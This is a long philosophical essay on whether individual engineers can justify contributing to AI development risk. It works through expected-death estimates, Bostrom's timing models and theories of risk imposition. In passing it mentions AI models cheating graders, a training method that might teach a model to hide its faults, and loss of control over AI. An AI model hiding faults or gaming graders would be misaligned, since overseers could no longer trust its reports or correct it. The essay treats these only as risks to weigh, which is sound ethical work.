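A critic may suspect that this distinction is an excuse for inconsistency. Ruth tells journalists that AI might kill everyone, then goes to work and behaves as though it won't. If anyone complains, she says she believes in the danger but doesn't accept it as a premise in her job.

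The critic can draw on Cohen's own example. A defence lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is not guilty, even if she doesn't believe it. But courts also have prosecutors and judges, so someone else has the job of raising what she sets aside. Ruth's laboratory may have a safety team, but laboratories rarely have anyone as independent as a prosecutor. If she sets aside her belief at work, it may have no influence on the project.

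In the contractor example, the planner accepts the pessimistic price because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. If Ruth accepts an optimistic figure because it lets her keep working, she also has a practical reason, but she gets the benefits and other people bear the harm if she is wrong. For planning safety tests, the pessimistic end of her range is usually the better premise. Using it for everything would be a mistake, though, because comparing the worst case for harm with the average case for benefit would make almost any project look bad.

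*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) examines a related problem. Suppose you think the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 80%, and someone offers you two bets. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees $5. But if you use 80% when considering Bet A, you expect to lose $5 and refuse. If you then use 10% for Bet B, you expect to lose $7.50 and refuse that as well. You have turned down a guaranteed $5, even though both numbers are within your range.

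Lennertz thinks people in such cases can reasonably accept a precise number to make a decision, and can sometimes change it later. He considers it irrational to switch back and forth quickly and without effort. An engineer does something similar if she uses a high estimate of AI risk when asking for a larger safety budget and a low one when deciding whether to work on the next model. Both estimates may honestly reflect her uncertainty, but she picks the one that suits her each time.

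An engineer can therefore draw this distinction without being evasive. She is evasive if she concedes an estimate of the risk but never uses it in any decision where that might mean giving something up. A critic who wants to test Ruth's sincerity would do better to ask what she has done differently because of her estimate than to ask for the estimate again.

### When an engineer owes an estimate

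Most people who contribute to AI development don't owe anyone a calculation. A cleaner at Ruth's laboratory doesn't, and Leila may owe only a rough account of where her company's payments go. It is fair to ask an engineer for a calculation when she thinks a catastrophe is possible, has real influence or inside information, and defends her work by its results. Ruth meets all three conditions. If she says her work is net positive, she has already compared its benefits with its harms, and the people it puts at risk can ask what she included.

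She may owe much less than a precise figure, since the evidence is sometimes too thin for one. Lennertz quotes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody could say with any precision how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. One engineer's effect on the fate of humanity isn't much easier to judge, and "somewhere between slightly helpful and quite harmful" may be the most honest answer.

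A rough range can be enough to make a decision. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 80% and is wearing a $3,000 suede coat should take an umbrella whichever end is right. Likewise, if every value in Ruth's range supports the same choice, a more precise estimate wouldn't change her decision. The decision is harder when the range runs from helpful to harmful, as Carlsmith thinks it does for much work on AI. Ruth then has to act without knowing whether her overall effect is good or bad, and she can't avoid the decision by refusing to estimate, because staying in her job is also a decision. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes of AI risks generally that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence, but people have to plan as well as they can anyway.

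Humility becomes avoidance when an engineer applies it only to the harms, for example by confidently predicting cures for cancer while calling the harms too speculative to discuss. It's also a bad sign if she can't name anything that would change her mind. Drake Thomas, who was working on Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024, lists questions he would like outside critics to help answer, including whether the company's failures are large enough to make his contributions to it net negative. He admits that his social circle and his stable, high-status job put pressure on his judgement, but he thinks the value of his shares accounts for very little of his bias. He says readers are entitled to doubt that last claim.

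Carlsmith tries to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave his job, and says he would leave if he came to think the job was a mistake. Neither he nor Thomas has published an estimate of his own effect on the risk. But both have said what they are unsure about and what might count against them, which gives critics more to assess than a figure of 25% alone would.

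## Estimating the expected harm of one engineer's work

If Ruth does owe her critics an estimate, she can start with how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of her, and then ask how much harm the lost time does. Multiplying five terms gives an answer:

expected deaths = M × s × k × h × N

M is the number of months by which the engineer's team brings dangerous AI forward, s is her share of that effect, and k is the fraction of her share that remains after subtracting what a replacement would have contributed. Each month of lost preparation adds h to the probability of a catastrophe, which would kill N people.

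All the inputs in this example are invented. Ruth's team has 200 people and brings dangerous AI forward by one month, so an equal share is 1/200 of a month. If she turned the job down, someone else would do most of what she does, which leaves 20% of her share. Her effect is therefore

1 × 1/200 × 0.2 = 0.001 month,

or about 44 minutes. If each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, those 44 minutes add one in a million. Some people who work on AI safety call a change of this size a microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom equals 8,000 expected deaths.

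The figure of 8,000 deaths is an expected value. Ruth's 44 minutes will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will lead to one that kills everyone.

### The risk that a lost month adds

The hardest term to estimate is h. It is roughly the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of that chance that one more month of preparation would remove. If the chance is 10% and a month of preparation would remove a hundredth of it, h is 0.1 percentage points, as in the example.

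Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligent AI are often around 5%. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 10% or more. The paper uses 15% in its own model but describes the studies behind the figure as very uncertain.

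There is even less evidence about what a month of preparation achieves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models AI laboratories that divide their computing power between safety research, capability research and customers. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Losing a month of that research could therefore do serious harm or almost none, depending on how productive it is.

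Gan's other model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), shows how large h could be in a dangerous scenario. Three laboratories race for 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Arriving a month sooner adds 0.083 to the cumulative hazard H, which is the monthly danger added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so this raises it by about two percentage points, from 75% to 77%. With that value of h, Ruth's 44 minutes would add about 20 microdooms instead of one.

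Gan presents these numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model can also give the opposite result. Some of the danger comes from building a stronger system and some from having a powerful system in use. If nearly all of it came from having the system in use, and safety research didn't help, going slowly would only expose people to the danger for longer. Then h would be negative, and Ruth's speed would make people safer.

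### The lives that a delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay costs 2.5 million lives, and bringing AI forward by 0.001 month saves 2,500. Ruth's work then has a net expected cost of 5,500 lives instead of 8,000. If B is the number of lives that AI would save each month, then

net expected deaths = M × s × k × (h × N − B).

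The result is zero when h = B/N, which is 2.5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.03 percentage points per month.

| Added risk per lost month | Microdooms from 0.001 month | Expected deaths | Net result after saving 2,500 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 | 800 | 1,700 lives saved |
| 0.03 percentage points | 0.3 | 2,500 | About even |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 8,000 | 5,500 lives lost |
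| 1 percentage point | 10 | 80,000 | 77,500 lives lost |

Ruth's share and replaceability are outside the brackets, so they change the size of the result but not its sign. If she were so hard to replace that her whole share counted, every number in the last three columns would be five times as large, but the break-even point would not change. Similarly, if her company's payments to laboratories give Leila a hundredth of Ruth's effect, her work is expected to cause 80 deaths and save 25 lives. Two engineers who only speed up AI and who agree about h, N and B must therefore agree about whether their work is good or bad on balance, even if their jobs are very different.

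There are two exceptions. One is an engineer who slows AI down by taking a job, for example because she would otherwise have done more capability work at a rival laboratory. The other is an engineer who affects the risk in some way besides speed. For example, Anton might speed AI up as much as his replacement would but sell graders that are harder to cheat, which the formula leaves out.

The break-even point depends heavily on what the engineer counts.

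| Assumption changed | Break-even added risk per month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.031 percentage points |
| AI would prevent all deaths, not half | 0.063 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.006 |
| A catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 0.063 |
| There is a 25% chance that AI goes so badly that it saves nobody | 0.023 |
| Extinction also prevents 72 billion future lives | 0.003 |
| For each month gained, the same tools help safety researchers cut the risk by 0.05 points | 0.081 |

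Counting future generations can lower the break-even point much further, because 72 billion is a small number if humanity survives for a million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this way of thinking to "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and argues for judging AI with the same tools as other policies. It is right that most policies don't depend on people who may live in a million years, but few others carry a chance that nobody will be alive then. Someone who gives future people even a little weight will want a much lower h before judging faster AI worthwhile.

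Direct safety benefits move the break-even point the other way. In the original example, the team's work would do as much good as harm if it also helped safety researchers reduce the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. Owen has a better chance of meeting this condition than Leila, because university safety groups use his agent. But a laboratory may respond to a safer method by moving faster. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) warns that actors who care only about their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk.

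If AI arrives 44 minutes earlier and every later step also moves 44 minutes earlier, the number of lives saved is the same whether the rollout is fast or slow. Cures have to go through trials, and poor countries may wait years for them, but each patient would still get them 44 minutes sooner. The benefit disappears only if something else determines when patients get the cures, such as a hospital-building programme that would finish at the same time anyway.

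Counting years of life instead of lives can change the comparison. The people killed in a catastrophe would have had an average of about 40 years left. If AI brought only ordinary medical progress, and each patient it saved gained ten years, the 2,500 lives saved would amount to 25,000 years, against 320,000 years lost, and the break-even point would fall to 0.008 percentage points. If AI could end ageing, the patients would gain far more, but the victims of a catastrophe would also lose the long lives they could have had, so the result would be close to the original one.

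### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a large risk from AI may be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but he will die without it. People are likewise already dying, at a rate of 170,000 a day worldwide.

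His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, it would fall to 33%.

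This model says little about Ruth, who can't choose between AI now and no AI ever. Bostrom's second model, which lets safety improve with time, is closer to her case. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous yearly rate r. People die at a rate of m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives about eight months. Slower safety progress can make the best delay shorter, since waiting then achieves less.

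But the death rate in the model is too high for short delays. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the total from his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today won't die for decades, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than in the model. With the present death rate of about 0.78%, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so 11 years is too long, but on these inputs the best delay is probably several years. In a preface to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom rightly asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

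His more detailed models divide the wait into the period before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence and a pause between having that system and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down.

If Bostrom is right, h depends on which month Ruth removes. Losing a month this year may do little harm if the laboratories pause for longer at the end. But a better coding tool keeps working once the dangerous period begins, and a laboratory in a close race may not pause. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead. In Gan's racing scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when laboratories are moving at full speed. An engineer who relies on Bostrom's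 advice should therefore have some reason to expect the pause.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that decisions about AI should weigh benefits as well as harms, but he finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about the far future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Häggström answers that a researcher is also responsible for which half of a question he publishes first.

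Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people do accept dangerous operations. But many people want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue, and an estimate of life expectancy leaves these wishes out. Bostrom argues that people's concern for living relatives roughly cancels out, because the young and the old care about each other. That argument can't cover concern for people who don't exist yet. Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom never asks whether people consent to the risk, a question that counting lives can't settle.

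In an online discussion, one participant thought that for someone who cares only about people alive today, slowing AI for a year makes sense only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. He warned that a society that kept accepting a 1% risk each year would more likely than not be extinct within a century (the chance is about 63%). Another participant replied that the choice about AI doesn't repeat every year, because once AI has solved ageing there is no reason to take the gamble again. But this participant also thought AI is so dangerous that waiting about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense even for someone who cared only about the living. So leaving out future people weakens the case against speed, but it doesn't show that the present speed is right.

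### Where microdooms come from

People use the word "microdoom" in arguments about both safety careers and harmful ones. A 2023 online post used three simple models to estimate how much one more safety researcher would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Its author called the models "extremely naive" and assumed that the total risk from AI was above 20%.

| Model | Main assumptions | Estimated effect of one career |
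|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people work on safety, 100,000 would be ideal, and an ideal workforce would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 microdooms averted |
| Unequal impact | 350 people have together cut the risk by 10 points, with 10% of them responsible for 90% of the effect | 31 averted by the median person, 286 on average |
| Steady growth | Going from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by another 10 points, with each person adding the same amount | 10 averted |

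The first model assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. Its answer matches the calculation

0.2 × (ln 351 − ln 350)/ln 100,000,

which is just under 50 in a million. But on that curve, the first 350 people have already achieved about half of what 100,000 could, cutting the risk by roughly ten percentage points. Nobody has shown that they did, so the estimate for the next researcher depends on a very generous view of the earlier ones.

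The second model divides an assumed achievement among the people who produced it, instead of estimating the effect of adding a person. Parfit described this mistake with his example of the trapped miners.

Ruth's one microdoom of harm isn't directly comparable with these estimates, so they don't show that a short spell of safety work could make up for years of capability work. The post covers whole careers, doesn't subtract what a replacement would have done, and assumes a large risk that safety researchers are good at reducing. Ruth's estimate covers one project and counts only 20% of her share. Applying the same 20% to the steady-growth model would give two microdooms for a whole career.

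People who disagree about the value of the future can still compare projects in microdooms. One may count 8 billion lives at stake and another 10²⁰, but both can discuss whether a project adds one microdoom or ten. A commenter on the post noted that people also disagree about how long the dangerous period will last, which affects their estimates. Someone who expects another century of danger will estimate a larger benefit from a safety method that works every year than someone who expects another ten years.

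### Objections to the numbers

An equal share of the team's effect may not reflect how much difference Ruth makes. In a large project, an additional worker usually adds less than the average. If progress grows with the square root of the number of engineers, removing one from a team of 200 slows it by about 0.25%, half of her 0.5% equal share. But if only Ruth can repair a fault that holds everyone up, her absence could slow the project far more. The replacement term doesn't correct for these differences, because it covers who else would take the job and not how much the job adds.

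A month saved now may also bring dangerous AI forward by less than a month. In Gan's racing model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research takes only 22 months instead of 18, because it reaches the later stages with more chips. If new chips and power stations don't arrive any sooner, Ruth's team may spend the time she saves waiting for them. Both problems affect the size of her estimate more than its sign.

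The invented probabilities are a more serious problem because they can change whether the estimate shows lives saved or lives lost. Nobody has measured h, and even a seemingly modest range of 0.01 to 1 percentage point gives results from 1,700 lives saved to 77,500 lost. Ruth would mislead people if she gave only the middle estimate of 5,500 lives lost. Even if there is a 90% chance that h is 0.01 and only a 10% chance that it is 1, the average is about 0.11, more than three times the break-even point.

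A commenter on the microdoom post criticized estimates built from guesses more broadly, arguing that charity evaluators have found that promising figures usually look worse after investigation, so a surprisingly large result should make people doubt the calculation before they act on it. This is a good reason to expect one engineer's true effect to be smaller than a formula suggests. But the same discount applies to the estimate of 2,500 lives saved, which depends on a guess that AI would prevent half the deaths in the world.

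Some people would ignore a one-in-a-million chance. They often ignore risks of that size in their own lives, and a theory in which tiny chances of enormous harm outweigh everything else can lead to absurd results. Another commenter on the post assumed that 10³⁶ people could one day live in the Milky Way and calculated that each second of a typical safety researcher's work might be worth 10²² lives. He took this as a reason to rely less on such calculations.

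Ruth's case is different because only her own contribution is tiny. She thinks catastrophe is a real possibility, and many people are adding to the risk at once. If 100,000 engineers each add one microdoom, together they add ten percentage points, or possibly more, since employers couldn't replace all of them at once. Each of Glover's bandits could also have said that a single bean was too small to count. The objection is stronger against estimates that depend on trillions of future people, where almost any probability above zero can outweigh everything else.

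People can also easily choose inputs that give the answer they want. Suppose Ruth estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe and thinks a month of preparation removes a hundredth of that risk. Her work is then harmful on balance. If she halves both guesses, h falls to 0.025 percentage points and her work saves lives. Neither change would look dishonest to a colleague. Critics can likewise include more future generations in the estimate until the result is as bad as they expected.

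Häggström thinks Amodei is intelligent enough to see what is wrong with Bostrom's reasoning, but worries that he may accept it because he wants to press ahead, more for glory than for money. That is a guess about Amodei's motives, and engineers who oppose AI development have motives too. A better safeguard is for Ruth to write down her inputs before she multiplies them, then ask someone who disagrees with her to choose h. She can also publish the break-even point alongside her answer, so readers can apply their own view of the risk.

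### Decisions the estimate can inform

The estimate is most useful for comparing options that share the same uncertain inputs. Suppose Ruth can choose between two assignments. The first brings AI forward by 0.001 month. The second brings it forward by half as much and also helps safety researchers avert 0.3 microdooms. The second saves 1,250 fewer lives through earlier cures but 2,400 more through its safety benefit. If lost preparation adds to the risk, the second also adds less risk, because it speeds AI up less. It is therefore better for any h of zero or more, and Ruth can choose it without knowing whether either assignment is good on balance.

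The same arithmetic can inform decisions about whole teams. If a lost month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, a laboratory that delays its project by a month, without a rival taking its place, prevents 8 million expected deaths but loses 2.5 million lives. Its leaders might then spend a great deal to find out whether 0.1 is too high. They would learn much less from a more careful count of the project's engineers, because that number doesn't affect whether the delay saves more lives than it loses.

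A rough estimate may be enough to show Leila that she should pay more attention to product changes that help users catch errors than to her tiny effect on laboratories' revenue. Anton could use one to decide how much time to spend making a grader harder to cheat. Neither could use an estimate to work out how much blame they deserve, and an expected net benefit wouldn't show that it's acceptable for them to expose other people to the risk.

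## When exposing others to a risk can be justified

Suppose Ruth estimates that her project adds a tenth of a microdoom, which is 800 expected deaths, and saves 2,500 lives by bringing cures forward. Even though the estimate favours her project, she still exposes eight billion people to a little more danger without asking any of them. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not it occurs.

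If only expected value matters, Ruth may do the work as long as its benefits exceed its harms and she has no better option. Many philosophers think a net benefit isn't enough to justify putting someone else in danger.

### What a total leaves out

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that comparing expected deaths works well when there are many accidents. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance averages out over that many accidents, so the law will save about a hundred people a year. Expected deaths are a less reliable guide to the outcome of a single choice. A 0.1% chance of killing 50 people has a lower expected toll than a 10% chance of killing one, but someone who makes that choice once can't know which option will kill fewer. Grouping many decisions together restores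 some of the averaging, but Hansson thinks no group is large enough to average out a nuclear war, and the same is true of an AI catastrophe. A defender of comparing expected deaths can still reply that a smaller chance of disaster is better than a larger one, even if people face it only once.

Hansson also objects that a total doesn't show who benefits and who bears the risk. A polluting factory may bring a country enough money to outweigh the illness it causes, while its neighbours bear all of the illness and get little of the money. In another of his examples, a chemical plant has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which amounts to ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman gives the lower total, but Hansson thinks a rational manager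 could refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the man and infringe his rights. Most people would probably feel differently if he volunteered, which suggests that consent matters as well as the expected number of deaths.

Ruth's total has a similar problem, because it is favourable on average but not for everyone. She gives the average person a one-in-ten-million chance of dying in a catastrophe and about a one-in-three-million chance of getting a life-saving cure in time. But a healthy 20-year-old is only about a tenth as likely as the average person to die in any given month, so the chance that the earlier cure saves her is about one in 32 million. That is less than a third of her chance of dying in a catastrophe, while a 75-year-old with heart disease gains far more than he risks.

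### A right not to be put at risk

One way to protect the 20-year-old is to say she has a right that others not put her at risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson examines this idea, which she calls the Risk Thesis, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She imagines a landowner who throws a log onto the public highway while clearing his land. A man who walks there every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. If imposing any risk infringes a right, the landowner has infringed this man's right, and also the right of a man in Hong Kong who might have flown in and tripped. Thomson would rather avoid that conclusion. Limiting the right to high risks doesn't help much, because it's unclear how high the risk must be, and the log could have caused anything from a bruise to a broken neck.

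Thomson explains why these acts are wrong without appealing to a right against risk. Playing Russian roulette on an unsuspecting man is wrong because the risk is high and nothing justifies it. Throwing the log is wrong mainly because it's illegal, and one reason for the law is that the danger would rise dramatically if everyone could dump debris on the road. If the town had set aside that stretch for dumping, the landowner would have done nothing wrong. Ruth's contribution is like one log among many thousands, except that explaining how it puts a man in Hong Kong at risk doesn't require a far-fetched story.

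Anyone who believes in a right against being put at risk has to explain why people may drive. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to the worry that such a right would rule out all ordinary activities. One sets a threshold below which a risk infringes no right. The other accepts that people may sometimes infringe rights, but must then compensate.

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives a counterexample to the view that we may expose someone to a risk whenever the chance of harm is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. A man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at his neighbour. His chance of killing her is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but he has plainly wronged her.

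A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a danger over more people. Someone who tips a toxic chemical into a pond might give one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river instead, a million people downstream each get a one-in-a-million chance, and the chemical will probably harm at least one of them. The threshold would allow him to use the river but not the pond. It would also allow Ruth's project, which exposes far more people to risk than the river does.

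Compensation works better for driving than for AI. A driver's insurer can pay an injured pedestrian, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If an infringement is acceptable only with compensation, AI companies would have to compensate people in advance. This reply may also make rights too easy to override. In Smith's example, a man makes toast, with perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If he infringes her rights every morning, and wanting toast is enough to justify it, her rights give her little protection.

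Smith suggests a second way to measure risk, by how much special explanation the harm would need. If the toaster kills the neighbour, there must be an explanation, such as faulty wiring, but if the revolver kills her, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith thinks we have a right that others not expose us to harms that would need no such explanation, however improbable they are. Ordinary driving usually doesn't violate this right, since a fatal crash needs an explanation such as ice or a distracted driver.

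It's unclear whether Ruth's work passes. Her defenders can say that if people lost control of an AI system, something must have gone wrong, such as a test that missed a fault. Her critics can answer that a laboratory with no plan for controlling superintelligence should expect to lose control of it. They can add that if a catastrophe happened because safety work finished slightly too late, it would be no stranger for the decisive delay to come from Ruth's 44 minutes than from anyone else's. If the critics are right, the tiny probability is a weaker defence than it seems.

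None of this explains why a risk matters if no harm follows. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on a person can reduce her autonomy. If someone lays traps where she might walk, she has fewer safe paths, even if she never steps on a trap. He accepts that some risks don't do this, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from a person who lives in a city. He needs exceptions like this to permit driving, but it's hard to say where they end. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" people's options only metaphorically. The metaphor fits the AI industry better than it fits Ruth, because people can't avoid an extinction the way a pedestrian can avoid a busy road, and Ruth's 44 minutes by themselves remove no option that people had before.

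### A fair system of risks

Hansson also thinks people have a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override it. To work out which ones, he proposes rules and revises them when they fail. A rule that any greater benefit justifies a risk would let a factory poison its neighbours if the nation profited enough. Requiring the benefit to go to the person exposed would forbid driving, because she gains nothing from a stranger's trip across Stockholm.

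So Hansson adds reciprocity. A driver accepts a risk from other drivers, and they accept the same risk from her. But people don't always exchange the same risks. A man may live beside a factory whose product he never uses, while he uses the product of a distant factory whose neighbours bear the risk. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks and requires it to leave each exposed person better off. Finally, he adds a fairness condition to rule out a society where a lower class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing from it. The resulting rule permits exposing someone to a risk only if the whole system is fair and that person gains from it.

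The risk that driving imposes on others can be justified if people who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and if the poor don't have to live beside all the motorways. It is harder to decide what counts as the system when the risk comes from AI. An AI company could include all of modern technology, which has made most people better off, and almost any single risk could then be justified. A critic could include only frontier AI and ask what a farmer without electricity has gained from it. It seems that a benefit can't justify a risk if people could have the benefit without that risk. By that standard, the success of ordinary software does little to justify a race to superintelligence.

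This rule is the most useful so far for an engineer. It permits the risks of everyday life, but Ruth now has to show a reason that justifies exposing this particular farmer. That the risk is worth taking overall doesn't count as one.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists also think Ruth must be able to justify her work to each person separately. For them, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. They compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding complaints up, but they disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed.

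Suppose a disease will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a limp. Another fails in one child in a thousand, so about a thousand die, but it leaves the rest healthy. Before anyone is vaccinated, every child may have better prospects with the second vaccine. But if we compare outcomes afterwards, a child who died after getting the second vaccine has a much stronger complaint than a child left with a limp by the first.

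Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view, which compares people's prospects. This view easily permits driving, because a pedestrian's complaint about the small risk to her is weaker than the complaint drivers would have against a ban. Driving is the hardest case for the rival *ex post* view, which compares outcomes. Over a year, traffic in a large city is almost certain to kill someone, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any driver's complaint about taking the bus. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the *ex post* view while accepting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

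Critics of the *ex ante* view think its implications are worse. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists would find them very hard to accept and should judge by outcomes instead. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the view gives weight to irrelevant information about people's identities. For example, if doctors learn which children the vaccine will fail to protect, those children's prospects become hopeless and their complaints could block the vaccine, though no more children will die than before. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view can't explain why victims of everyday risks deserve compensation. If a pedestrian's prospects were good enough to justify the traffic, it's hard to say what complaint she has after a car hits her.

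Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, the chance that exists in the world, rather than by risk that reflects our ignorance. That could matter a great deal for AI, because a training method that Ruth thinks has a 5% chance of teaching a model to hide its faults may already be certain to do so or certain not to. If so, the 5% reflects her ignorance, and on this view she can't use it to discount the complaints of the people she might endanger.

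An AI catastrophe also differs from traffic, which kills only some people. If Ruth's work contributes to such a catastrophe, everyone will be a victim. Whether the risk can be justified also depends on whether people are complaining about Ruth or the whole industry. Each person's complaint about her alone is tiny, and so is a sick man's complaint if she stops. But if the industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person's complaint about it is enormous, and so is the sick man's complaint if the industry stops.

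Comparing individual complaints one at a time can give a strange answer. Suppose a dying man would gain ten years from a fast AI project if it goes well, while a child with 70 years ahead of her would get the same benefits from a slower, safer one. If the fast project has a 10% chance of causing extinction, he expects to gain about nine years from it and she expects to lose seven. Under a rule that the strongest individual claim wins, the fast project should go ahead even if two billion children are in her position. Adding up everyone's expected gains and losses has its own faults, but it avoids this result.

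### Foreseeing harm without intending it

Ruth doesn't want anyone to come to harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good aim even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that aim. In a standard example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Another attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians. The doctrine can permit only the attack on the military target.

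The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional Catholic version with four conditions:

1. The act itself must be good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person must not will the bad effect, and should avoid it if she can get the good effect without it.
3. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad effect.
4. The good effect must be good enough to compensate for the bad one.

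Ruth meets the condition about the act itself if there's nothing wrong with making a model better at long programming tasks. A critic will say she doesn't meet it if they think it's wrong in itself to help build something that people may be unable to control.

An engineer who doesn't intend a catastrophe still has to look for a safer way to do the same good. If her laboratory hopes to help find cures and could do so at much less risk with a narrower model or a few more months of testing, her good intentions don't excuse her from trying the safer approach.

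The condition about means is easier for her to meet. Patients benefit because research goes faster, not because people have less time to prepare, though a critic may find it hard to separate those two effects. An engineer who released a faulty model to frighten governments into regulating AI would clearly fail this condition, because she would be using the harm to do good.

Ruth has to return to her estimate to show that the good effect is good enough. A doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he foresaw the death but didn't intend it. Ruth likewise can't say that earlier cures compensate for the added danger without some idea of how large each is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the certainty of the harm, its closeness to the act and the strength of the person's duty to prevent it. Ruth's contribution is small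 and remote, which helps her case, but people who work on dangerous technology have a strong duty to prevent disasters.

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on some risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. Ruth might delay her project for another month of tests and lose a bonus. Owen might add a confirmation step even though it will annoy his users. The same conditions permit driving carefully to the shops but not driving at twice the speed limit to save a minute, even if the driver means no harm.

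Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. So a critic who accuses Ruth of intending the danger may only be restating the view that her work is wrong.

### The four engineers and the people they expose

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make decisions about it. Ruth is in all three groups, because a catastrophe would kill her too, she earns a good salary, and she makes some of the decisions. The farmer without electricity is only in the first. Sharing the danger may show that Ruth is sincere, but it doesn't entitle her to accept it for him. As Hansson pointed out in his earlier paper, it matters whether someone trying to make a fortune risks her own life or another person's.

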